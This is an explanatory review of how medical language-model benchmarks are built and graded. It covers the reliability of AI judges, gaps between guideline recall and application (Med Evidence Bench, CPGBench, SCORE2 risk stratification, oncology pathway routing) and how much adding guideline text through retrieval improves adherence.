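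Test makers can reduce some of the disagreement by supplying missing facts. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the facts were complete but the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. However, missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Replacing the strictest graders would make little difference, because few physicians were consistently harsh or lenient.

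### A judge can agree with physicians and still be wrong

Kaul and Khurshid object that agreement has no fixed relationship to the truth. They looked at 5,105 judgments on whether an answer was free of factual errors, each made by GPT-4.1 and two clinicians:

| | Both clinicians: no error | Clinicians disagree | Both clinicians: error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1: no error | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
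| GPT-4.1: error | 221 | 208 | 205 |

All three agreed in 66.2% of the cases. Even if they were right in all of those, GPT-4.1 could have been right anywhere from 66.2% to 100% of the time, depending on who was right in the rest. Nobody checked the answers against independent evidence, so the data cannot narrow that range.

The table also shows that GPT-4.1 was a lenient judge. It passed 246 (55%) of the 451 answers in which both clinicians found an error, and rejected only 6.5% of the answers that both accepted. Yet it agreed with the average clinician 78.5% of the time, slightly more often than the clinicians agreed with each other (75.4%). Most answers were acceptable to everyone, which raised the agreement rate.

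This kind of leniency matters most when the judge needs medical knowledge to apply a criterion. The judge can check whether an answer recommends a double dose of warfarin just by finding the recommendation, but it needs accurate medical information to check that an answer contains no factual errors. If the judge and the tested model learned the same outdated dose from similar training text, the judge will probably accept the mistake. It may also share the tested model's bias toward long, confident answers or certain phrases, especially if one company made both.

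A second judge from another developer can expose some of these problems. *ClinConsensus* pairs GPT-5.1 with a judge built on Qwen3-8B under physicians' supervision. But changing the judge also changes the measurement, as the pathway scores in MEGA-CDP showed. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test for a UK government evaluation toolkit, uses GPT-4o mini as the judge by default, so its default scores are not directly comparable with those assigned by GPT-4.1.

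### Physicians' opinions and guideline text

Even a perfect judge can only apply the criteria it is given. *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) criticized HealthBench for relying on expert opinion instead of guidelines with a recorded version. A physician in one country may expect a test or drug that another country's guideline doesn't recommend, and an answer that follows that guideline would then lose points.

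Kaul and Khurshid tried to trace the HealthBench Professional criteria that concern clinical facts or decisions, and found that about 86% rest directly on a passage in a guideline or similar document, so most of these criteria reflect more than personal preference. But a rubric can draw every criterion from a guideline and still omit the guideline's main recommendation, so the 86% figure doesn't show that the score measures adherence.

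Kaul and Khurshid don't regard the figure as good news. Large studies estimate that doctors follow guidelines in only about 55% to 60% of actual care. The two researchers suspect that physicians who write criteria for an abstract exercise defer to the guidelines and leave out much of what they know from practice.

Some of that knowledge is hard to write down. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), 20 clinicians wrote rubrics for software that drafts medical notes, taking a median of 18 minutes per case. They trusted the results, but found several kinds of clinical reasoning difficult to turn into criteria, and one complained that the rubrics were too generic for some situations. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to check such rubrics. A clinician picks the best and worst of several notes, then writes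 the criteria, and an automated grader applies them three times to test whether the preferred note scores higher. This shows whether the rubric captures the clinician's opinion, but someone still has to compare the rubric with the guideline to find out whether they agree.

### Errors hidden by the average

A model's average score can rise while some of its answers get much worse. After Cura 1T was trained to include points it had been omitting, its score on HealthBench Professional rose from 0.503 to 0.601. But its score fell by 0.252 on a subset of cases that had deteriorated, and its developers undid the change. A subset of deteriorated cases shows a fall by definition, and some of the fall may be due to chance, but the developers would have missed it if they had looked only at the average.

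The direction of an error can matter as much as its frequency. *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?* (Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu, 2026) tested four models in late 2025 on 26 yes-or-no questions about vital pulp therapy, dental treatment that tries to keep the living tissue inside a damaged tooth. If a model endorses a rule where it doesn't apply (a false positive), a dentist may preserve tissue when the tooth needs more extensive treatment. A false negative may lead to unnecessary treatment of a tooth that a conservative procedure could have saved.

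The researchers asked the questions with and without an instruction that the model was an experienced endodontist, a specialist in this kind of treatment. With the instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash still had few false positives but gave more false negatives, while DeepSeek-V3 had fewer false positives and no false negatives. These patterns are tentative. The differences between models in how the instruction affected accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.079), and the 3,744 answers came from only 26 questions, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent answers would. Even this simple format required judgment from the graders, because the models replied in ordinary prose. The graders usually counted a reply with no clear yes or no as wrong, although caution might sometimes be the better advice.

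*A Multidimensional Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses* (Böyük, Karahan Gün and colleagues, 2026) put 75 questions based on the 2024 European hypertension guideline to ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek in March 2025. Two cardiologists gave each answer a pass or fail for accuracy, relevance, completeness, consistency, and freedom from bias and misinformation, with a kappa of 0.82. Each pass counted as one point, for a total out of five. Here too, a good total could hide a serious fault, since the sample answers in the paper each scored four out of five despite failing on bias and misinformation.

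The models' accuracy ranged from 49.3% to 60.0% and did not differ significantly. Gemini was more consistent than ChatGPT, with 66.7% of its answers passing compared with 46.7%, a statistically significant difference. Consistency here meant that a model's advice on related questions fitted together. The researchers collected only one answer to each question, so they did not test whether a model would change its answer if asked again.

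Güngör Us and colleagues put each question to each model 36 times over three days and found no significant effect of day or time of day on accuracy. But average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose one model gets the same 90 of 100 questions right every time, while another has a 90% chance of getting any question right on each attempt. Both average 90%, but a hospital could identify the ten questions the first model gets wrong and not use it for them. The second model could get any question wrong, and its chance of answering a given question correctly five times in a row is only 0.9⁵, or 59%. Researchers can distinguish the two only by examining the results for each question across repeated runs.

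## Can models apply the guidelines they can recall?

Language models now correctly answer nearly every multiple-choice question about what a guideline recommends, but they score far lower when they have to apply the guideline to a particular patient. The gap comes partly from a real weakness in the models and partly from how researchers build and grade the two kinds of test. Med Evidence Bench, which a Chinese team published in November 2026, shows both causes and covers models released as late as August of that year.

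### From multiple choice to laboratory reports

Physicians wrote the test's 1,536 items at three levels. The 319 guideline-knowledge items are multiple-choice questions about a single recommendation. Each of the 852 standardized scenarios briefly describes a patient and gives the clinical question, with only the facts needed to answer it. The 365 real-world scenarios are complete, anonymized laboratory reports with a little background about the patient. They include irrelevant results and don't state the problem, so the model has to identify a guideline's rule as relevant before it can apply it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* calls this step evidence activation, to distinguish it from applying a rule to a question already posed.

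One of the published examples concerns scarring of the liver in a patient with fatty liver disease. Doctors can estimate the risk of advanced scarring with the FIB-4 index, which combines the patient's age with three routine blood results:

FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT).

AST and ALT are liver enzymes, and platelets are the cells that help blood to clot. On commonly used cut-offs, a value below 1.3 makes advanced scarring unlikely, and a value above 2.67 calls for further tests or a specialist. An invented patient aged 55 with an AST of 60, an ALT of 64 and a platelet count of 150 has an index of

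(55 × 60) / (150 × 8) = 2.75,

which is just above the upper cut-off. A question at the first level might ask what the cut-off is. A standardized scenario might list the four values and ask how likely advanced scarring is. In a full laboratory report, the same values would stand among many others, with two moderately raised enzymes, a platelet count at the low end of normal and no mention of scarring.

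The team tested eight general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and two medical systems, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence. These were the lowest and highest scores at each level, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Level | Items | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | 0.975 | 0.997 |
| Standardized scenarios | 852 | 0.292 | 0.658 |
| Laboratory reports | 365 | 0.182 | 0.447 |

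At the first level, the best model answered 318 questions correctly and the worst answered 311. That difference is too small to predict which model will do better with patients. Rankings also changed between the other two levels. OpenEvidence rose from seventh on the standardized scenarios to first on the laboratory reports, while Qwen3.8-Max fell from third to ninth.

### A score that a single dangerous error can cancel

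Physicians wrote a rubric for every item and linked each criterion that makes a medical claim to a passage in a specific version of a guideline or similar source. The researchers then calculated what they call the Evidence Trace Score:

score = (points earned on items without a safety-critical error) / (points available on all items).

A model scores zero on an item if it makes even one safety-critical error, such as altering a laboratory value or recommending something that could cause harm. Under this rule, the answer that recommended loperamide for the child with diarrhea would score zero instead of 65% and would no longer beat the answer that mentioned only rehydration salts.

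Such errors were too rare to explain the low scores. On the laboratory reports, the models incurred 4.5% of the available penalty points on average. Each report has about two safety criteria, so if they all carried equal weight, the errors would have cancelled at most about 9% of the answers. The models lost most of their points for things they left out or got wrong without endangering anyone.

For the laboratory reports, the researchers sorted the criteria into six stages of reasoning. The middle column below shows what each stage would involve for the invented liver patient, and the last gives the average over the ten models:

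| Stage | In the liver example | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying clinical information | The enzymes are raised | 0.770 |
| Calculation | The FIB-4 index is 2.75 | 0.392 |
| Matching evidence | A named guideline sets a cut-off for this index | 0.165 |
| Applying evidence | This patient is above the cut-off | 0.366 |
| Recommendation | The patient needs further tests or a specialist | 0.160 |
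| Avoiding critical errors | The answer misuses no value or cut-off | 0.955 |

All ten models did better at applying evidence than at finding it, which would be impossible if a model had to complete each stage before the next. The grading probably explains this. To earn the points for finding evidence, an answer had to state the relevant rule and name its source, usually a Chinese guideline or consensus statement, but the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. A model could therefore reach the right conclusion about the patient and still lose those points for not citing a source.

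The researchers defend the requirement because a citation lets a clinician check the advice. The requirement moderately affects the overall result for laboratory reports. If all criteria had equal weight, the models would have averaged about 0.33 over the first five stages, and about 0.40 without the matching stage. The requirement may matter more for the standardized scenarios, where about three quarters of the criteria that earn points belong to a group that includes tracing the evidence.

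The prompt may also have lowered the scores for recommendations. A model asked to interpret a report may explain the results correctly and stop there, and these scores don't show whether it would have recommended the right next step if asked. The calculation stage is also ambiguous because it covers both recognizing that there is an index to calculate and doing the arithmetic.

### What else changed between the levels

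The researchers warn that the fall in scores doesn't measure difficulty alone. The first level uses multiple choice and names the guideline in the question, while the other two require free text and are each graded with a different kind of rubric. The levels also cover different clinical content, so a model's failure on a laboratory report usually can't be compared with its answer to a question about the same rule.

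All the materials were in Chinese, the patients were Chinese, and most of the guidelines came from China, so an answer based on equivalent international guidance may have received no credit. No physicians took the test, which makes the low scores hard to judge. An experienced doctor given the same request to interpret a report might also leave out the name of a guideline or the advice to repeat a test, and could score close to 0.447 or far above it.

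Grading free text adds some uncertainty. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Three physicians checked 1,296 of its judgments, all on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers to 159 laboratory reports. The judge's overall macro-F1 of 0.930 was similar to the physicians' average of 0.904, calculated by comparing each physician with the other two. Agreement was weakest on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly, which is the skill the test was designed to measure. The judge's kappa there was 0.70, and the physicians also found it hard to agree, with individual values from 0.48 to 0.69. The researchers did not check the judge on the standardized scenarios.

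Longer answers also scored higher. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 of the scenarios. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 506 characters to 1,905, and Qwen3.8-Max's from 824 to 2,519. Scores rose by an average of 0.058 for every additional 1,000 characters, which is enough to reverse a close comparison. Over both kinds of scenario, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro scored 0.359 with answers averaging 2,277 characters, and GPT-5.6-sol scored 0.345 with answers averaging 889. After an adjustment for length, GPT-5.6-sol led by 0.371 to 0.318. The adjustment did not change the order of the models on the laboratory reports, and the effect of length is far too small to account for the fall from the first level.

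The change from multiple choice to free text is probably more important. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used free text and rubrics at every level of a test with 92 questions on lung cancer. GPT-5 scored almost as well when asked what to do for a patient whom the guideline covers (0.68) as when asked for facts from the guideline (0.72). Claude Opus 4 scored much lower on the patient questions, at 0.42. When the evidence was sparse or conflicting, GPT-5 fell to 0.45 and the other four models to below 0.35, but those cases had no clear recommendation to apply.

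GAPS has only 17 questions about patients whom the guideline covers and seven about uncertain cases, so its results are imprecise. Still, GPT-5's recall score of 0.72 suggests that if Med Evidence Bench had tested guideline knowledge with free-text answers graded for completeness, its first-level scores would probably have been well below 0.975, and the fall to the second level would have been smaller.

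### Spotting a recommendation in a conversation

Tan and colleagues tested two tasks on the same recommendations, so the clinical content did not differ between tasks. Their test, CPGBench (March 2026), contains 32,155 recommendations from the guidelines of nine countries and regions and two international organizations. For each recommendation, a language model wrote a conversation in which a doctor gives a patient the recommended advice.

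In the detection task, the tested model reads the whole conversation and must list every guideline recommendation mentioned there, with the title of the source guideline for each. In the adherence task, the conversation stops just before the doctor first gives the recommended advice, and the model writes the next reply without further instructions. GPT-4o judges whether the target recommendation appears in the list or the reply.

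If the patient were the boy with diarrhea, the detection test would use a conversation in which a doctor tells his father to give rehydration salts and zinc, and the model would have to pick out that advice. In the adherence test, the conversation would end with the father's last question, and the model would have to suggest the salts and zinc itself.

Tan and colleagues tested eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025. Six of them cover the full range of results, all in percent:

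| Model | Detecting the recommendation | Naming the guideline | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 29.7 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6 | 13.2 | 50.0 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1 | 4.8 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 7.9 | 41.8 |
| Huatuo-o1-7B | 77.3 | 3.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4 | 5.3 | 21.8 |

GPT-5 was the newest of the eight models, so these rates describe an earlier generation. The comparison between the columns should stay useful longer than the rates themselves. Tan and colleagues call the difference between detection and adherence a know-do gap, although both tasks are written exercises.

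Subtracting adherence from detection has two faults as a way to estimate how many recommendations a model knows but fails to apply. For GPT-5, the subtraction gives 16.3% of the recommendations. Tan and colleagues make the same calculation for each specialty and suggest that detection can serve as an upper bound on adherence.

First, detection hardly measures guideline recall. A model that had never encountered the World Health Organization's guidance could still copy "salts and zinc" from the doctor's words. It could also pass by listing every piece of advice in the conversation, because the judge checks only whether the target recommendation is included. Naming the guideline does depend on memory, but it is too narrow a measure, since a model may have learned a rule without learning the title of the document that contains it. Llama 3 8B and GPT-5 had almost identical detection rates, although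 GPT-5's adherence was nearly three times Llama's.

Second, two overall rates do not reveal how the results overlap. Suppose detection did measure knowledge perfectly. If GPT-5 had detected every recommendation that it later followed, the share it knew but did not apply would be

79.5% − 63.2% = 16.3%.

But if it had detected every recommendation that it failed to follow, the share would be

100% − 63.2% = 36.8%.

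The true figure could lie anywhere between these two, and only the paired results for each recommendation could settle it.

A model can also follow a recommendation without knowing the guideline. Tan and colleagues inspected 20 cases in which GPT-4o's advice matched guidance published after the model's release. Some of the guidance repeated older documents, and some called for encouragement or empathy that the model would probably have shown anyway. In another case, the guideline recommended the cancer drug tebentafusp, and the judge accepted a general remark that immunotherapy might be an option.

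The adherence rate also has weaknesses. The judge scores only the next reply, so a model that first asks whether there is blood in the boy's stools could fail even if it would have recommended the salts and zinc one turn later. When a guideline advises against a treatment, a model may pass just by not mentioning it. Human graders checked 600 replies and rated about 44% as only partly matching the recommendation. The judge had to mark each of these as adherent or not, and it rejected 57% of them. Counting all the partial matches as adherent would have roughly doubled the adherence rate that the human graders found. The kappa of 0.70 between the judge and the human graders excludes these partial matches.

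Despite these problems, the differences between the models' adherence rates are large enough to take seriously, because every model was tested on the same conversations and scored by the same judge. Adherence was slightly lower on 6,632 recommendations that an automatic filter marked as safety-critical, where delay or omission could cause severe harm within hours or days. GPT-5's rate fell to 61.3% and Llama 3 8B's to 16.7%. Detection, however, rose for all eight models, so the urgent recommendations seem to have been easier to spot in a conversation.

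### When the answer depends on a calculation

The comparisons so far show that models fail, but not which step goes wrong. A study of heart disease prevention comes closer to an experiment, because the researchers replaced some steps with a calculator and checked whether the answers improved.

European guidance from 2021 uses a formula called SCORE2 to estimate a person's risk of a first heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years. The inputs are age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and two cholesterol values. A doctor then places the patient in one of three risk categories, using thresholds that depend on age. For example, a ten-year risk of 8% counts as very high at age 48 but only high at 52. Doctors categorize patients with certain conditions, such as established artery disease, without using the formula.

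In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30 invented outpatient notes, each in Portuguese and English versions. The models had to extract the risk factors, decide whether SCORE2 applied, estimate the risk and name the risk category. Three cardiologists set the reference answers.

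All the models extracted the standard risk factors from the notes accurately. Their F1 scores, which fall when a model misses or invents facts, were between 0.97 and 0.99. But the models named the right category in only 42% to 67% of cases. Their scores on a weighted kappa that penalizes a miss by two categories four times as heavily as a miss by one ranged from 0.40 to 0.69.

For the 20 notes to which SCORE2 applies, the researchers then entered the facts each model had extracted into a spreadsheet that used the published formula and applied the thresholds automatically. The weighted kappa rose from 0.61 to 0.90 for GPT-4o and from 0.15 to 0.87 for GPT-5 Nano, the weakest model. Every model reached between 0.85 and 0.90. The extracted facts were almost always good enough for a correct answer, so most of the errors must have come in the later steps.

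It is less clear which of the later steps was at fault. The prompt did not include the SCORE2 formula, its thresholds or the detailed rules for exceptions, so the models had to recall them. The formula has separate coefficients for men and women and an adjustment for region, which doctors look up or leave to a calculator. The spreadsheet supplied both the missing knowledge and the arithmetic, so a model with poor arithmetic and one that could not recall the coefficients would both have improved.

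Some of the mistakes do seem to come from misapplying the thresholds. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 each gave a numerical estimate in all 40 answers about notes to which the formula applies. In 9 to 13 of those answers, the category did not match the model's own estimate. (The paper reports even lower consistency for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that model gave only 18 numerical estimates, and the calculation seems to count the missing ones as contradictions.) Errors in the estimates were also large enough to change a patient's category. They averaged between 1.2 and 3.2 percentage points, usually on the low side, and the high-risk category is only five points wide. An estimate of 9% for a 55-year-old whose true risk is 11% would put the patient one category too low.

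Other models wrongly treated the formula as inapplicable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left it out of 55% of the answers that required it. Most models rarely made the opposite mistake of using the formula for a patient it did not apply to.

Eight clinicians also classified the Portuguese notes. Their pooled kappa was 0.52, lower than the best models' values, and individual values ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. The reference answers came from cardiologists who were concentrating on an exact calculation, which put ordinary clinical judgment at a disadvantage. However, six of the models sometimes missed by two categories, which no clinician did.

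For risk scores, a fairly simple remedy is to have the model extract the facts and pass them to a program that calculates the score. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (2026) notes that links to external calculators have already improved models' numerical accuracy, though mostly on invented vignettes and short case reports. Lu and colleagues got a similar result using Qwen3-8B with fixed decision trees and no medical formula.

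### Finding the right part of the guideline

Many recommendations require no calculation. For example, choosing rehydration salts and zinc depends on recognizing which kind of illness a child has. When a guideline is long, a model can also reason correctly from a section that doesn't apply to the patient.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested this kind of navigation in May 2026. They derived 1,586 questions from National Comprehensive Cancer Network guidelines and gave them to nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 37.2% of its answers fully correct. For 35.7% of the questions, none of the models gave a fully correct answer.

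The models did best when they had to distinguish between the options at one point in a pathway, scoring between 21.3% and 49.7%. The best score for choosing the initial pathway was 19.1%. On questions where the patient had to move to a different section of the same guideline, the best model scored 14.0%, and six of the nine scored below 3%. In a typical case, a woman whose breast cancer has spread to her brain needs the section on brain metastases, even if her earlier treatment followed the section on drugs for breast cancer.

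Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lack the judgment to decide which set of rules applies. That is plausible, but the grading may exaggerate the problem. A program with fixed rules graded the answers, partly by comparing their wording with the reference, so it could fail to recognize a correct destination that the model described differently. Two oncologists agreed with 93.1% of the grades they reviewed, but they could see each grade before deciding whether it was right. Every model gave a plainly wrong answer to the same nine questions. The researchers list an ambiguous routing target as the cause for six of them, so some questions may not have made clear where the patient was supposed to go.

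Scores on the laboratory reports in Med Evidence Bench offer some independent evidence that models do better when a report points clearly to the problem than when they have to recognize it from several results. All ten models scored between 0.667 and 0.861 on acute pancreatitis, which blood tests often reveal through a sharp rise in one or two enzymes. Scores ranged from 0.050 to 0.658 on one form of drug-induced liver injury, where a model has to connect a pattern of results with a medicine. However, each condition has only a few reports, and their rubrics differ.

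In a real consultation, the model may not start with the relevant facts. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared exam and guideline questions with simulated conversations in which the model had to question a dental patient. In conversation, the models struggled mainly with gathering information and keeping track of it, and less with knowledge. The study also tested the models with the whole case provided at once, which helps separate poor questioning from poor reasoning. The 16 models tested on MEGA-CDP also did worse when they had to ask for the facts, for the same reason.

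### Knowing the next step without choosing it

A model sometimes mentions the correct next step in its reasoning but gives a final answer that is not fully correct. Zhang and colleagues' scoring program flagged this in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the lowest and Qwen 3.6-Plus the highest.

The paper describes the flagged answers as showing a gap between knowledge and action, but some of them have a simpler explanation. Often, the guideline allowed two or three treatments, and the model listed the right one among them before asking for more information. Such a list doesn't show that the model knows which treatment suits the patient. The paper is also inconsistent about what the model should have done. In one place it describes these questions as requiring the model to choose, and in another as cases where the model should request more information before acting. This makes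 it hard to tell when hesitation was a mistake.

Training a model to commit more readily could make matters worse. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were the two most decisive models in the study. In about 21% of the guideline questions, they acted when they should have stopped for more information or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. The other seven models did so in 4.2% to 7.7%. Being more decisive did not make the two models more accurate, and they scored 30.2% and 15.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap between reasoning and decision largely because it committed so often, even when it was wrong.

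Caution can also be the right response when a question lacks necessary information. In the European heart study, two of the notes omitted the patient's smoking status, which SCORE2 requires. GPT-5 declined to name a category for either note in either language. The researchers counted all four answers as incorrect, but a doctor might well have asked the patient about smoking before deciding.

### Which explanation carries the most weight?

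Reluctance to commit seems to be a minor cause of the errors. The models in the oncology study failed to give a fully correct answer to between 63% and 84% of the guideline questions, but at most about 9% of all items had the right step in the reasoning and not in the answer. Even if all of those were failures to commit, most of the errors would have another cause.

Missing knowledge is harder to rule out. Given the near-perfect multiple-choice scores in Med Evidence Bench, current models probably know the main recommendations in widely used guidelines. But recognizing the right cut-off among several options, in a question that names the guideline, is easier than remembering it without help. A model that answers such questions correctly might still misremember the cut-off for the liver patient. Gaps in detailed knowledge are most likely where an answer depends on exact numbers, as in the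 SCORE2 formula, or on a rarely cited guideline.

The evidence is strongest for errors in calculation and in following rules, because Ferreira Santos et al. and Lu et al. both changed those steps and saw the answers improve. But both studies used models that are now old or small, and a current model with a calculator may have much less trouble. The failure to notice which rule applies may persist longer, because a calculator can help only after someone recognizes that an index is relevant. So far, the evidence for this failure comes mainly from comparisons between different questions, with different rubrics and sometimes unclear answers.

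For the same reason, none of these studies gives a reliable figure for the gap between guideline recall and guideline application. To measure it, researchers would have to test both on the same recommendations, in free text and with the same standard for a correct answer. Suppose a model stated 90 out of 100 rules correctly, then applied 60 of those 90 to a matching patient. It would have failed to apply 30 rules that it had stated correctly. The researchers could then repeat those 30 cases with one change at a time, such as adding a calculator, pointing out which problem to consider, or asking for a definite decision, and see which failures disappeared.

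## Does giving the model the guideline solve the problem?

Giving a model the guideline removes most of its errors when the text is a short excerpt that applies to the patient. It helps less when the model has to find the right document or read a long one, and an outdated or foreign edition can make the answers worse than giving no guideline. This matters because clinical software increasingly uses retrieval, which finds guideline text and adds it to the model's prompt before the model answers. Many vignette tests are closed-book, so the model has neither the guideline text nor a search tool.

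The models tested on MEGA-CDP had the full guideline in the prompt and still got many outcomes wrong. But to find out how much the guideline helps, researchers have to test the same model on the same cases with and without it.

### Google's benchmark

Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for seven of Google's Gemini models in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*. They took the guidance from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. Each article, called a monograph, covers one condition and draws on several guidelines, with expert opinion where the evidence is limited. Adherence in this study therefore means agreement with one publisher's summary of the guidelines. The researchers used 436 monographs, 354 of them US editions and 82 International editions of the same topics.

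Gemini 3 Flash turned the US monographs into treatment trees and lists of diagnoses, tests and complications, then wrote patient cases from them, much as GPT-5.2 did for MEGA-CDP. Automatic checks passed 32,621 cases. The researchers drew a core set of 3,200 from these, with 800 each on diagnosing, choosing tests, choosing treatment and dealing with complications. Specialist clinicians did not write or check the individual cases.

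The tested model reads a case and writes a management plan, along with a list of conditions that could explain the illness. Another Gemini model, 3.8 Flash, compares the plan with the reference answer and gives it one of four grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adherent | Matches the recommendation or is an acceptable alternative | An equivalent drug from the same class |
| Minor deviation | Not the best choice, but safe | Leaving out routine monitoring |
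| Moderate deviation | A significant omission or poor choice, without immediate risk of severe harm | Leaving out the first-line treatment |
| Major deviation | A forbidden treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed sign of mortal danger | Routine follow-up for an emergency |

Adherence is the share of plans that get the top grade. The judge considers the worst grade first and works upward, so good advice elsewhere in a plan cannot offset a dangerous drug. A plan that sends the patient to the right specialist or to the hospital doesn't have to list what the staff there would do next.

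### How much the text helped

Without any help, adherence ranged from 71.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 83.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers then added text to the prompt in several ways. In some runs they supplied the monograph behind the case, either in full or as an excerpt containing only the relevant section, such as the treatment tree. In others the model had to choose up to five monographs from a list of 354 titles. These are the adherence rates for three of the seven models, in percent:

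| Text in the prompt | 3.1 Flash Lite | 3 Flash | 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 71.6 | 74.8 | 83.1 |
| Web search results | 71.9 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| Full monographs chosen by the model | 73.2 | 82.1 | 88.9 |
| Excerpts chosen by the model | 78.5 | 86.2 | 91.3 |
| The correct monograph in full | 77.5 | 87.0 | 92.4 |
| The correct excerpt | 86.1 | 93.0 | 96.2 |

The weakest model with the correct guideline excerpt did better than the strongest model without it. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the excerpt cut the share of plans below the top grade from 16.9% to 3.8%. Web search added only 0.8 percentage points on average across the seven models. Having a model write four plans and merge them added 2.2 points without any outside information. The cases came from US monographs, and the researchers suspect that the models had already learned most of what a search would find.

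No working system should be expected to reach 96.2%, because the excerpt is the text from which Gemini 3 Flash wrote both the case and the reference answer. The excerpt also reveals which condition to consider and whether the question is about tests or treatment. The result shows that the model can usually apply a rule once someone has found it. It doesn't show why the model failed without the excerpt, because the excerpt would help both a model that had not retained the rule and one that had retained it but failed to recall it.

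Major deviations were rare throughout. Gemini 3.8 Flash made them in 0.49% of its closed-book answers and 0.18% of its answers with the correct excerpt.

### Finding the right document

When Gemini 3.8 Flash chose up to five monograph titles, they included the one the case was based on for 97.3% of treatment cases, 88.8% of cases about tests and 88.0% of cases about complications, but only 56.1% of diagnosis cases. A treatment case usually makes the condition clear, so the right title is easy to spot. But a patient who is tired and forgetful might have an underactive thyroid, depression or anemia, so a system that looks up guidance by condition needs a good guess at the diagnosis before it can find the right page.

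The figure of 56.1% makes the effect on the answers look worse than it was. Retrieval failed most often on diagnosis cases, where the models needed it less. The strongest models scored close to 90% or above on diagnosis and complications, and lower on tests and treatment. The measure also counts only one monograph as correct, even if another contains the same advice. On the other hand, retrieval could be harder in a hospital. The list in the test always included the right monograph and had only one edition of each, while a hospital's library may hold overlapping guidelines and old versions, and may have nothing on the patient's condition.

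Letting the model choose more titles did not solve the problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 87.0% adherence with a single title, and adherence hardly rose once it could choose more than three. When allowed up to nine, it picked 6.2 on average, which made it more likely to include the right monograph but also several irrelevant ones.

### Picking the right branch

All seven models did worse with the full monograph than with the excerpt, even when the monograph was the correct one. A monograph covers many kinds of patient, and a model can follow the advice for the wrong kind. In one case, a patient had a compressed nerve in the lower back and measurable weakness in the foot, which calls for an immediate MRI scan. Gemini 3.8 Flash ordered the scan in most runs with the excerpt, but usually delayed it with the full monograph because it applied the rule for uncomplicated back pain of less than six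 weeks.

An excerpt can also leave out something the model needs. For a patient with Crohn's disease and an infected channel near the anus, the excerpt was the section on tests, which did not mention antibiotics because they appear in the section on treatment. The model ordered every test but omitted the antibiotics, which it included when it had the full monograph. Such errors were much less common than errors caused by too much text.

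Gemini 3.8 Flash lost about as much adherence in finding the right document as in picking the right branch within it. Replacing the full monographs it chose with the correct one raised adherence by 3.5 points, and cutting that monograph down to the relevant excerpt added another 3.8. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the same two changes added about 4 and 9 points, so long documents are a bigger problem for the smaller model.

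The model still made some errors when it was given the guideline. One patient's blood counts were still falling 72 hours after a cesarean delivery. Under the guideline, a decline lasting more than 72 hours is a sign of leukemia, but the model diagnosed a complication of pregnancy and never mentioned leukemia. It seems to have given more weight to the recent delivery than to the time limit.

### Google's own judge, and a check from outside

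Gemini models extracted the guidance, wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers. The model that did the grading also ranked first. To check its grading, the researchers had physicians grade 200 AI-written plans, and the model's grade exactly matched the physicians' on 89.0% of them.

That agreement is less impressive than it looks. The physicians saw an earlier automatic grade and confirmed or corrected it, rather than grading from scratch. The researchers then adjusted the judge's instructions using the same 200 plans, so they had no new plans to test it on. The physicians gave 158 of the plans the top grade, so a judge that gave every plan the top grade would have matched them 79% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is about 0.67 when calculated from the published counts. The judge gave the top grade to 13 of the 42 plans that the physicians marked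 down. The physicians found a major deviation in only one plan, so there is almost no evidence on how well the judge detects dangerous advice.

These doubts affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between different texts in the prompt, since the same judge graded everything. Bergamaschi and colleagues tested only Google's smaller models, which is a bigger limitation. BMJ's license also prevents them from releasing the cases, so nobody else can rerun the test.

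Research from outside Google supports the main finding, although it used a different kind of question. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 50 questions about the German guideline on mouth cancer, with and without retrieval. Their system splits the guideline into passages of a few hundred words, searches them by meaning and by shared words, and adds the five best matches to the prompt. It found 92% of the passages that the researchers had marked as relevant.

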